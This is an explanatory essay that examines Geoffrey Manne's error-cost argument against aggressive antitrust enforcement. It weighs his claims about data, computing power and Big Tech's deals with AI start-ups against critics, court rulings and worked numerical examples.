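# Geoffrey Manne's law-and-economics case against aggressive antitrust and regulation of AI

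## Geoffrey Manne and the error-cost argument

Geoffrey A. Manne is an American scholar of law and economics, the field that judges legal rules by their effects on incentives and welfare. He is president and founder of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon. He writes mostly about antitrust, the body of law against monopolies and agreements that suppress competition. His central claim is that when a court or regulator cannot tell whether an unfamiliar business practice is harmful, wrongly forbidding it usually does society more harm than wrongly allowing it. This claim comes from general antitrust theory and is older than the AI industry. Manne and his ICLE colleagues have applied it to AI companies' data and computing power, to the deals between those companies, and to government regulation of AI.

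Manne took both his degrees at the University of Chicago and worked as a research assistant to Richard Posner, a judge and one of the founders of law and economics. His father, Henry Manne, was another founder. According to a biography that the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2022) filed with Congress, Manne practised antitrust law, taught at Lewis & Clark Law School from 2003 to 2006, and then spent three years at Microsoft, where he built its outreach programme for law-and-economics academics. He founded ICLE in 2009. He also co-founded Truth on the Market, a blog where academics and think-tank staff write about antitrust and regulation.

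The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) gets some of its money from industry, a fact critics have emphasized. Its *About Us* page lists "industry partners" among its supporters, without names or amounts. Google has been one funder. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the large technology companies, reports in *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers* (2018) that Manne disclosed Google's support in testimony to Congress and in some op-eds, but in only four of the ten papers he published between 2010 and 2016 on policy matters important to the company. An earlier survey by the group, *From the Data*, counts a paper that Manne wrote with Joshua Wright in defense of Google among the studies the company funded. Wright, a law professor, later became a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies. When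 the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, David Dayen, executive editor of the magazine *The American Prospect*, wrote that Manne had long defended Big Tech "and cashed in on his stance".

ICLE says it is independent, does no "contract" research, and lets its scholars choose the issues they think most pressing. That rules out commissioned papers, but not general support from companies that like the conclusions. In *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research*, Google called the survey "highly misleading" because the survey attributed to Google any work by any organisation the company had ever donated to. Fortune (2017) added that the survey's publisher had an undisclosed backer, Google's rival Oracle.

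Funding is a reason to check an argument closely, but it is a poor guide to whether the argument is right. The watchdog's 2018 list also includes Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton, two prominent opponents of Manne's position, because each consulted for a firm that had advised Google. Dayen notes that Google also funds the Brookings Institution, which publishes some of the calls for tougher rules discussed below.

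### From Easterbrook to Manne

Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who soon afterwards became a federal judge, gave the argument its modern form in "The Limits of Antitrust" (1984). He proposed that the law should minimise the sum of three costs: harmful practices that escape condemnation, beneficial practices that courts condemn or deter, and the expense of running the system. Economists call the first mistake a false negative, or Type II error, and the second a false positive, or Type I error. This method is called the error-cost framework. Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick had already used it in 1979 to study predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive out its rivals. In *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (2020), his fullest statement of the argument, Manne credits Easterbrook with extending the framework to antitrust in general.

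There is little to dispute so far, since a rule for minimising the cost of mistakes could favour strict or lax enforcement, depending on what the mistakes cost. Manne's further premise, that false positives cost more than false negatives, is controversial. He treats it as separate from the rule and acknowledges that many scholars reject it. He defends it in four steps.

Courts often err because the same practice can help consumers in one market and hurt them in another. Manne distinguishes between risk, where a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their odds, uncertainty, where only the outcomes are known, and ignorance, where neither is known. He puts most antitrust decisions in the last category. Economists model how a practice might do harm, and generalist judges must choose between those models on incomplete facts. In his view, more theory does not necessarily help, since it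 gives judges more models to choose from.

Precedent then spreads the mistake, because firms that were never in court also give up useful practices to avoid legal risk. If a court condemns a beneficial practice, Easterbrook wrote, "the benefits may be lost for good." In *The Easterbrook Theorem*, Wright and Mungan (2021) give the example of the Supreme Court's 1911 decision to ban manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices under any circumstances. Such minimums can do some good, since a retailer who cannot be undercut has a reason to spend money on demonstrations and advice. The Court did not abandon the blanket ban until 2007.

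On this view, the market helps correct false negatives. A firm that gets away with monopolising a market charges high prices, which attract rivals. As Easterbrook put it, "Monopoly is self-destructive." Wright and Mungan stress that he did not think markets corrected themselves perfectly. He argued that the lure of monopoly profit limits the cost of false negatives better than the legal system limits the cost of false positives.

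Manne and Wright added the last step in "Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust" (2010). They argued that judges and economists understand new products and business models least, so mistaken condemnations are more likely. These mistakes also do more harm, because a ruling against one innovator discourages others. The argument draws on the economist Ronald Coase's remark that when an economist meets a business practice he does not understand, "he looks for a monopoly explanation."

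American courts have accepted much of this argument. In a 1986 case, *Matsushita*, two American television makers accused 21 Japanese manufacturers of conspiring to raise prices in Japan to fund below-cost sales in the United States. The Supreme Court thought the scheme economically implausible, demanded stronger evidence than usual before such a claim could go to trial, and warned that mistaken inferences "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect." The Court repeated the warning in 2004, when it declined to widen a monopolist's duty to deal with its competitors. Wright and Mungan count at least fourteen justices who have voted for opinions along these lines. Those votes show how influential the premise is in law, but the justices did not measure error costs, so their agreement is weak evidence that false positives cost more.

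### A decision rule and an example

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see what the argument needs. The formula here is an illustration and not Manne's own. Let *p* be the probability that a practice is harmful, *F* the cost of a false positive and *N* the cost of a false negative. Condemning the practice has an expected error cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, since it is a mistake only if the practice was harmless or beneficial. Allowing it has an expected error cost of *p* × *N*. Leaving aside the cost of running the courts, condemnation is the better choice when

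*p* > *F* / (*F* + *N*).

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, which is the ordinary standard in American civil cases ("more likely than not"). Manne likewise says that this standard minimises error costs only when both errors are equally costly. If false positives cost more, a court should require more certainty before it condemns.

Suppose that banning a good practice does 60 units of harm, and that leaving a bad one alone does 10 units a year until new competitors put an end to it. If they take 2 years, *N* is 20 and the threshold is 60/80, or 75%, so a court should leave the practice alone even when it thinks harm is twice as likely as not. If they take 15 years, *N* is 150 and the threshold falls to 60/210, or about 29%. The court should then condemn a practice that is probably innocent, as long as the probability of harm is above 29%. The threshold matches the ordinary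 standard of 50% when entry takes six years. The firm's conduct and the quality of the evidence are the same in both cases, so the speed of entry alone determines whether the threshold is above or below that standard.

In this example, misreading novel conduct affects *p*. If judges habitually overestimate the probability of harm, they should lower their estimates. Precedent is meant to raise *F*, but a mistaken acquittal is also a precedent, and other firms can rely on it to copy a harmful practice. Manne himself says that decision-makers must weigh under-deterrence along with over-deterrence. If precedent multiplies both costs by five, *F* becomes 300 and *N*, in the two-year case, becomes 100, so the threshold is still 75%. Precedent raises the threshold only if bad rulings against firms last longer, or spread further, than bad rulings in their favour. The 1911 price ban is a striking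 example of a lasting error, but it isn't evidence of how long mistaken acquittals last.

The argument then depends mostly on the speed of entry, but many practices reach an antitrust court because someone alleges that they keep rivals out. If the allegation is true, the practice blocks the entry that is supposed to limit the harm from a false negative. In the model, harm is also a yearly sum that stops when entrants arrive, which does not fit irreversible harms.

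### Whether markets correct themselves

Baker, a law professor and former director of the FTC's economics bureau, attacked the premise in "Taking the Error Out of 'Error Cost' Analysis" (2015). He accepts the framework, which he notes Joskow and Klevorick used before Easterbrook, but disputes the assumptions conservatives make in applying it, above all that markets correct themselves quickly. In a passage Manne quotes, Baker says antitrust conservatives "systematically overstate the incidence and significance of false positives" and understate those of false negatives. In terms of the example, he thinks 15 years is often more accurate than two.

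In 2020, Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, and Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, went further and proposed reversing the presumption, arguing that markets naturally tend towards market power. They cited evidence that the margin between prices and costs had risen steadily since the 1980s, when enforcement became laxer, and that profits had grown from 2% to 14% of the economy over three decades.

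Manne's reply is strongest against the inference from concentration to harm. A market may have few firms because they exclude rivals or because they are better than their rivals. He cites Sharat Ganapati's work on American industries between 1972 and 2012, which found that growing concentration outside manufacturing went with rising productivity. He can also quote Scott Morton against herself, since she and two co-authors wrote in a 2019 paper that statistical comparisons of concentration with market outcomes deserve little weight in policy debates. They also wrote that weaker enforcement may have contributed to higher margins, but that a firm conclusion would need more research. Manne is less convincing when he cites a study showing that concentration rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally, as big chains opened branches in new towns. That finding matters a great deal for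 shops but has little bearing on a search engine, which has no local branches.

Manne relies on a review by two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, to answer the charge of lax enforcement. They reviewed a well-known book arguing that merger control had been too weak, which used seven mergers from the 2000s as evidence. They found that four had not raised prices, one had disputed results, and the authorities had successfully challenged another. Only the merger of the appliance makers Whirlpool and Maytag pointed to lax enforcement. This is a fair criticism of the book, but seven mergers is a small sample, and most disputes about digital platforms concern a dominant firm's conduct rather than its acquisitions.

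None of this measures how long monopolies last without legal intervention, and the example's result depended on that number. Manne more or less concedes this. He writes that evidence for Easterbrook's presumption is hard to come by, but "evidence to the contrary is just as unavailable," and he thinks the lack of knowledge itself counts in the presumption's favour. It is hard to see why. If nobody knows the size of *F* or *N*, nobody knows which is larger, and ignorance alone gives no reason to set the threshold above or below 50%. Doing either requires a further reason, and the reasons offered are the claims about precedent and entry, which are themselves in dispute.

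Wright and Mungan's defence has a similar limit. They show mathematically that if false positives are more costly than false negatives, courts should hold plaintiffs in monopolisation cases to a higher standard of proof than "more likely than not". They acknowledge that they largely assume this difference in costs and that it is very difficult to test, although they believe it exists and briefly justify that belief. Someone who starts from Baker's view of the costs can use the same kind of calculation to reach a lower standard.

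Hovenkamp (2026), one of Manne's opponents, argues in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that market share is a less reliable sign of power in digital markets than elsewhere, because users pay nothing, switch easily and often use several services at once. He points to TikTok in social media and to Grok and DeepSeek in AI as proof of how vulnerable dominant positions can be. This is a concession on the speed of entry, though it does not commit him to Easterbrook's ranking of the two errors. Grok and DeepSeek appeared within little more than two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas Facebook had led American social networking for nearly a decade when TikTok arrived in 2018. The wait in AI was well under the example's six-year break-even point and the wait in social media was well over it, so the answer may have to be worked out market by market.

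### Enforcement that arrives late

Another objection is that careful court proceedings take too long, even if the care is warranted. Bill Baer, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argue in *Too little, too late* (2026) that slow, after-the-fact antitrust enforcement cannot keep pace with fast-moving technology markets. Wheeler and Baer had already urged Congress, in *Google Decision Demonstrates Need to Overhaul Competition Policy for AI Era* (2025), to settle quickly how competition law should treat AI. They were responding to the Justice Department's case over Google's search business, which was filed in October 2020. Nearly five years later, the judge declined to break up the company. That autumn, another judge rejected the FTC's case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp,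 as the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026) recounts.

Two disappointments in court do not show that the law let harmful conduct through. Manne had already argued in 2020 that a shortage of cases brought and won could mean either that the system was failing or that it was working. Delay is a separate matter, which the example can also include. If a case lasts five years and the practice continues in the meantime, a ruling can prevent only the harm that would have come afterwards.

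| Years until entry ends the harm | Threshold if the court rules at once | Harm left to prevent after a five-year case | Threshold for a five-year case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0 | never worth condemning |
| 6 | 50% | 10 | 86% |
| 15 | 29% | 100 | 38% |

Delay makes lawsuits less worthwhile however quickly competitors enter, which supports Manne's argument against bringing them. The table leaves out deterrence, though, and even a late judgment may discourage the next firm. But the bottom row supports Baer and Wheeler, because where a monopoly lasts, waiting for the court wastes a third of the benefit. An ex ante rule, which sets duties before any harm occurs, would save it.

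Manne answers that mistakes are most likely when rules are made early. A detailed rule reflects what its drafters knew, and the technology changes after they write it. Case-by-case judgment after the fact (ex post) can take account of new evidence as it appears. He admits that vague standards deter bad conduct less effectively and cost more to administer. The choice is therefore between a better-informed ruling and a timely one, and which is preferable depends, again, on how long the harm would otherwise last.

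Manne and Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, try to explain in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia* (2021) why so many people expect the dominance of technology firms to last. They describe a dystopian bias, which leads people to assume that each new technology will entrench its owners for decades, and a nostalgic bias, which leads them to judge new business models against an idealised picture of the old ones. Manne and Auer's example of a failed dystopian prediction is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that predicted economic and population collapse within a century. They argue that critics of the platforms exaggerate the lasting advantage that data confers. They also argue that the critics' favourite remedy, making the accused firm prove its conduct harmless, brings a precautionary principle into antitrust. They want enforcement to continue under existing thresholds.

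The diagnosis has some merit, but bias among forecasters does not show that a particular forecast is wrong, and optimists can be biased too. Shifting the burden of proof means lowering the threshold below 50%. The framework itself supports doing this when false negatives do more harm than false positives.

Their main historical evidence is the government's case against Microsoft, filed in 1998. Pessimists feared then that Windows could not be dislodged, because developers wrote programs for the system most people used and people bought the system that had the programs. Manne and Auer say that much of what the pessimists feared never happened, for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit. It is difficult to establish that the lawsuit played no part, because Microsoft spent those years first in court and then under a settlement that restricted its conduct, and nobody can observe how it would have treated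 young rivals otherwise. The correction was also not especially quick. Web-based software had begun to loosen the hold of Windows earlier, but the iPhone came out in 2007, nine years after the government sued. At the example's invented rates, a nine-year wait makes *N* 90 and puts the threshold at 40%.

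## Whether data and computing power keep new AI companies out

Manne's argument depends on how quickly new competitors arrive. Several antitrust officials have doubted that AI start-ups can hold out for long against the incumbent platforms, the large technology companies established before generative AI (chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple). Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) quote two of them in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a filing to the US Justice Department. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that the authorities were still reeling from the concentration of the last generation of online businesses and "don't want to repeat the mis-steps of the past with AI". Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that companies which already dominate their markets may have a big head start in AI, because the technology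 needs so much data and computing power.

Officials worry about a feedback loop that economists call data-network effects, in which more users yield more data, the data improve the product, and the better product draws more users. They fear that the loop protects a platform in its own market and then helps it take over the next one, because what a company learns from search or social media may also help it build AI. In 2020, the European Commission acted on a similar fear when it let Google buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, only on condition that Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. If the loop is as strong as officials fear, data are a barrier to entry, a lasting obstacle that stops new rivals from entering a market or growing in it.

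### Manne's reply on data

Manne and Auer set out the reply in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), and the filing repeats most of it. They first argue that each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, so a company needs enough data but gains little from having the most. They quote the economist Catherine Tucker, who reviewed the research and found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data. They also argue that choosing data carefully can help more than adding data. In one of their examples, researchers greatly improved an image generator by training it further on a small set of very attractive pictures.

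However, that generator had already learned from a huge collection, and diminishing returns help a newcomer only once it has enough data that adding more makes little difference. In AI, the amount needed has kept growing. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, put the largest training set for a language model at 1.87 trillion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released the following year, on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

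Manne and Auer next argue that the most important datasets are often public. Their example, a collection of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, is a poor one because a few thousand exercises cannot teach a model language. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 article that builds on Manne and Auer's, Abbott and Marar give a better example, Common Crawl, which is a free archive of some 50 billion web pages. They also point to a growing trade in licensed data, whose owners have a strong incentive to sell to small firms as well as large ones. But they acknowledge that developers have already used much of the public web, and that a rising share of what is left is AI-generated text, which can make models worse.

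Manne and Auer argue that engineering matters more than how much data a company has. Google overtook Yahoo in search with fewer users and less data, TikTok grew despite Instagram's much larger audience, and Uber had no customer data when it took on taxi companies that did. In each case, they say, the better product came before the data. But these companies all succeeded, and nobody has counted the well-engineered start-ups that failed for lack of data. The examples show that a data advantage can be overcome, but not how often that happens.

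Manne and Auer also object to calling data a barrier to entry. Companies use data to make products better or cheaper. If that counts as a barrier, so does any improvement an incumbent makes, and the claim is "tantamount to an argument that competition itself is a cognizable barrier to entry". This is a good reason not to punish a company for having data, but a weaker reason to ignore data when estimating how long a monopoly will last, because rivals can still take fifteen years to overcome an advantage that a company earned fairly. And not every company earns its data fairly, as the Google search case shows.

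### Hagiu and Wright's model

Manne and Auer complain that the evidence for data-network effects is thin. They say that perhaps the fullest treatment of the subject is a theoretical paper, Hagiu and Wright's *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), which models two firms that improve their products by learning from customers. Learning across users, as when corrections from one customer of a writing assistant improve its suggestions to everyone, creates something like a network effect. Learning within a single user's history, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits, does not, but it makes it harder for that user to leave.

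In *Data-enabled learning*, a summary for non-specialists, Hagiu and Wright (2021) describe competition between an incumbent with more data and an entrant with less. The firm that offers customers the most value overall, counting what it will learn later, wins the market even if it starts behind. An entrant with a lot left to learn gains more from each new customer, so it is willing to charge less and lose more money at first. But if switching is costly and customers expect everyone else to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay even though they would be better off moving together. Outside that case, Hagiu and Wright think lock-in is less of a worry with data than with ordinary network effects, because a firm can buy data more easily than it can buy users.

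Forcing the leader to share its data can help or hurt consumers, depending on how far ahead it is. Suppose an incumbent's data make its product worth $10 a month more than an entrant's. The incumbent can charge almost $10 more and keep its customers. If a regulator makes it share enough data to narrow the gap to $4, it has to cut its price by about $6, and customers gain. Suppose instead that the firms are level, and that each new customer brings data worth $5 in future profit. Both firms will offer discounts of up to $5 to win that customer. If the law gives both firms the data regardless of who wins, customers lose the discount because neither firm has a reason to offer it.

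Manne and Auer warn in their main text that mandatory sharing "may sometimes dampen competition", but mention only in a footnote the finding that it helps when one firm is far ahead. That emphasis is fair for chatbots. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, looked at a ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In November 2024, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-placed one. When rivals are that close, the footnoted finding gives little support for forced sharing.

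### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Manne's main evidence is historical. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real chats. Yet OpenAI, a start-up without either company's data, released the first successful chatbot. In April 2023, five months after its release, ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors, while Google's competing chatbot, Bard, had 19.5 million.

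The comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because Google had opened Bard only in late March, to people on a waiting list in two countries. Similarweb, the web-traffic firm that compiled the figures, reported in the same post that Bard's traffic rose 187% in May. Manne and his colleagues were still using the April 2023 numbers in July 2024. By December 2025, according to figures Abbott and Marar cite, ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market and Gemini, Bard's successor, had 14.6%. ChatGPT's lead had fallen from more than ten to one to about four to one, although the comparison is inexact because the earlier figures count visitors and the later ones measure market share.

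The quality of the models changed faster than their popularity. When Vipra and Korinek first described the market in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. Fourteen months later, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google's Gemini 4 models are also among the strongest available.

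OpenAI's success shows that a company could build a leading chatbot without a platform's store of user data. It is weak evidence about the feedback loop among chatbots, because in 2022 nobody had a large stock of chatbot conversations to learn from. Anthropic's rise is a better test. By 2023 OpenAI had far more users than anyone else and, as Vipra and Korinek note, said it might use their conversations to improve its models. If that loop were decisive, Anthropic should have fallen further behind, but it took first place. Its rise is probably the best evidence for Manne's view of data, and it came after he made the argument.

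Google's recovery is further evidence that OpenAI's early lead did not shut others out. It also bears out Manne and Auer's prediction that the strongest competition for the AI leaders might come from incumbent platforms, so that holding those platforms back could leave consumers with less choice. But it weakens the inference they drew from Bard's slow start. If that start was evidence that Google's existing advantages counted for little, the recovery is some evidence that they count for more. It is unclear which advantages helped, since besides data Google had money, researchers, data centres and billions of users to whom it could show a new product. Data alone was not enough to put a company at the front, since Meta also had vast amounts of it and its best model was outside the top four in November 2024.

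### Google's search monopoly

In July 2024 Manne and his colleagues wrote that officials' worries about data rested on "little to no empirical evidence" in either the economic literature or the case records. One of those cases was the Justice Department's suit over Google search. The department argued that search algorithms constantly learn from what users type and click, and that Google's conduct denied its rivals the scale they needed to compete.

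Three weeks later, Judge Amit Mehta largely agreed. He ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, chiefly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, that this volume helped it improve its results, and that the default deals kept rivals from gaining the scale to catch up. The ruling is the strongest evidence against Manne's position on data, because it rests on a full trial and concerns a real market. It also counters the objection that a data advantage comes only from having a better product, because Google did have a better product but also paid for the defaults that brought in some of its data.

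Judge Mehta found that data had protected Google for years, but that new technology was starting to weaken that protection. In September 2025 he ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results. Hagiu and Wright's model supports an order like this because Google was far ahead. Mehta refused to go as far as the government wanted, partly because he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search engine had been for decades.

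How much of this applies to chatbots depends on what they learn from. A search engine needs clicks to learn which page best answers a rare query, while a language model gets most of its knowledge from text that other people wrote. Abbott and Marar rely on this difference to argue that the size of the user base matters less for AI models, especially specialised ones, though they accept that Google's many users improve its search results.

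Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that the difference is smaller than it looks, because platforms combine several kinds of data. Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, distinguishes a company's own user data, licensed data, material collected from the web, and synthetic data generated by AI models. Each makes the others more valuable. Google can train models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks its terms of service. It can also collect publishers' articles for its AI answers, because publishers fear losing their place in its search results if they refuse. Good synthetic data, which Manne and Auer suggest as a substitute for real data, comes from good models, which first had to be trained on the other kinds.

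Radsch shows convincingly that data from one business can help another, which Manne and Auer tend to play down. But Radsch does not measure how much combining the data improves a model or how long it delays a rival. Radsch also finds that exclusive licences are "extraordinarily rare" and concludes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while they remain rare. Reddit, for example, licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI, although for a time only Google's search engine could index the site. Radsch's list of dominant AI firms also includes OpenAI, which had no store of data from another business when it started. The complaint that Mehta's remedies ignored AI is also overstated, since his order bars exclusive distribution deals for Google's Gemini app as well as for search.

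### One AI market or many

Radsch thinks antitrust law misses this kind of power because it is applied to one market at a time. Manne and his colleagues want it applied to even narrower markets. Before a court can decide whether a company's market share is too large, it has to define the market. The filing describes AI as a stack of different products: chips, data, training methods, and applications from translation to self-driving cars. Some of them compete with things that aren't AI. A language model may compete with human translators and customer-service staff, and a data-analysis tool may compete with ordinary statistical software. If a court leaves out those alternatives, it will overstate the AI company's power.

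The usual test of a proposed market is whether a company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is too narrow. Human translators may well have limited the price of a translation model when its quality was doubtful and its price was not far below theirs. They limit it much less once the model is good and costs a tiny fraction of a translator's fee, because few customers would go back to paying a person over a 5% rise. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Manne's point is sound as a method, but it probably brings fewer products into the market now than it did in 2024.

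If AI is many markets, his own evidence is also limited. ChatGPT's success shows that a newcomer could enter the chatbot market, but it shows very little about the markets for chips or cloud computing. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, partly acknowledges this when he writes that competition can thrive at one layer "even if another is concentrated".

### Computing power

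Kanter named both data and computing power, but Manne's reply is almost entirely about data. His article with Auer mentions computing power only in quotations from other people. The filing mentions chips as a layer of the stack, says several platforms are designing their own chips to depend less on the chipmaker Nvidia, and suggests that start-ups can use the platforms' infrastructure. Neither text argues that the cost of computing is too small to keep new companies out.

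Vipra and Korinek think economies of scale are a more serious obstacle than the network effects of AI models, which they regard as fairly minor. Training a model is very expensive, but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $10 billion a year on training and $20 a year on serving each user. With 500 million users, its cost is $40 each. A rival with 50 million users and an equally good model has a cost of $220 each. To match the leader's price, the rival would need someone to cover its losses until it had grown.

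They did not think this would stop everyone. In 2023 the estimated cost of training GPT-4 was $100 million or more, which they judged too low to deter entry for long. They expected the real barrier to appear as models grew, leaving a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition among the companies behind them. They also noted that ways of getting by with less data tend to use more computing power, since a company has to run models to produce synthetic data. Some of Manne's answers to the data problem therefore make the computing problem worse.

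A year later, Korinek and Vipra had to revise their picture because competition at the frontier was "fierce" and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which they thought showed how open the market was to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". By the earlier calculation on speed of entry, 17 months is fast enough to favour leaving the leading companies alone. But very few people can spend what Musk did, and Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration.

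The amounts have since become much larger. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. The figure overstates what a new company would need to enter the market, because it covers future years and some of the computing will presumably serve paying customers, whose numbers have been growing quickly. Still, a new company that wanted to match Anthropic would have to persuade investors and suppliers to back it on something like this scale before it had Anthropic's customers.

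Abbott accepts that frontier models are expensive to build, but says antitrust law distinguishes between a high cost and an unlawful barrier. He and Marar go further in their joint article, arguing that the need for capital is not a barrier where capital markets work well, because investors will fund any entry that promises a good return. This may be the right test of whether a company has broken the law, but it does not settle how long customers would have to wait for a competitor, and the harm from a false negative depends on that wait. Investors can decline to finance a challenger for sound commercial reasons and leave a monopoly in place for years.

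The nearest thing to an answer in Manne's filing is open models, which anyone can download. A start-up can build on a model that Meta or another company has already trained and avoid the initial cost of training. The filing quotes Susan Athey, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, who thought that two or three good open models might be enough to keep the commercial ones in check. Abbott cites Stanford University figures showing that on some tests the gap between the best closed and open models fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Open models provide real competition, but only as long as some company will pay to train them and give them away. A start-up that wants to train its own frontier model still needs a very rich backer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both found backers among the incumbent platforms.

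## Big Tech's deals with AI start-ups and cooperation among AI developers

A platform's investment can cover a start-up's computing costs, but it may also give the platform influence over a company that would otherwise have challenged it. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), summarizes what the agency learned from its earlier study of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The CMA had found that partnerships between model developers and cloud-computing companies were widespread. They could help developers get scarce computing power and bring models to market faster, but incumbents could also use them "to quash competitive threats".

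In April 2024 the CMA asked for comments on three AI partnerships, deals between an incumbent platform and an AI developer that fall short of a full takeover. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, Microsoft had invested in the French developer Mistral, and Microsoft had hired staff from Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and Zuniga (2024) replied that the public evidence might not justify a merger investigation of any of them.

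### The case for leaving the deals alone

Manne and his co-authors argued mainly that the platforms had not gained control of the start-ups. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, about 22% of the company's $18.4 billion valuation, but according to press reports, it had no seat on the board and no special voting rights. Microsoft's $16 million investment in Mistral, valued at $2.1 billion, gave it a stake of less than 1%. In the Inflection deal, Microsoft instead hired two of the company's three founders and paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to sell Inflection's model through its cloud service. Manne and his co-authors accepted that the licence might give Microsoft some limited control, but saw no evidence that it did. They wrote that hiring the founders did not fall under merger law.

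They also thought a false positive would be unusually harmful here. Founders and investors put money and years into a start-up partly because a large company may buy it, so a regulator that seems hostile to such purchases discourages people from starting companies. They quoted President Macron's warning that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent", and suggested that Britain could attract the investment that tougher European rules drove away. They added that competition law should not give way to national ambitions.

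Two months later, in their filing to the US Justice Department, Manne and colleagues explained how these deals could make AI markets more competitive. A start-up that chooses a platform's money over another investor's presumably gets something extra. That could be a bad sign, since a platform that expects monopoly profits can afford to overpay, but they saw more innocent explanations. Platforms are rich and used to taking risks, so they can quickly buy shares in a start-up for a sum that might worry a smaller investor. They also own data centres that let the start-up grow faster and more cheaply. This makes it a stronger competitor to OpenAI, which might welcome a decision by the authorities to block a rival's funding.

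Anthropic fits this account, since it raised money from Amazon and Google and later produced the top-ranked model. It is less clear that Anthropic needed those particular investors. Manne and colleagues themselves note that AI start-ups were raising large sums elsewhere, including $6 billion for Musk's xAI. The best argument for the deals, that blocking them would do a lot of damage, holds only if other money is hard to find. But in that case the main worry about the deals also applies, because the platform has a lot of power over the start-up when they negotiate.

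Their remaining argument is about hold-up, in which one partner exploits an investment that the other cannot take elsewhere. Suppose, hypothetically, that moving its software from Amazon's chips to another company's would cost Anthropic $100 million. Amazon could then raise its charges by almost $100 million before Anthropic had a reason to switch. But if Amazon owns 22% of Anthropic, every $100 it extracts this way costs it about $22 through its own shares. A minority stake therefore reduces Amazon's incentive to raise its charges but does not eliminate it.

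Manne and colleagues cite a theory by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in which owning an asset gives stronger protection against hold-up. The owner decides everything the contract leaves open, so the other party cannot use those gaps to demand better terms. That protection depends on control, which Manne and colleagues say these stakes do not confer, so the stakes probably give only modest protection.

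### Influence without control

The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that British law allows a merger review when an investor gains "material influence" over a company, even without control. An investor with material influence can affect the company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals, while an investor with control can decide it. Influence may come from contracts as well as shares. In AI cases the CMA has considered whether distribution agreements and commitments to buy computing power make the developer dependent on its partner. The deal must also be large enough, which means that either the developer's UK turnover exceeds a threshold or the two companies together supply more than 25% of some product or service.

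The CMA ruled on five AI deals under this test, including two that were not in its April 2024 request.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | UK turnover and combined market share too small for review |
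| Google's parent, Alphabet, and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no move to control |

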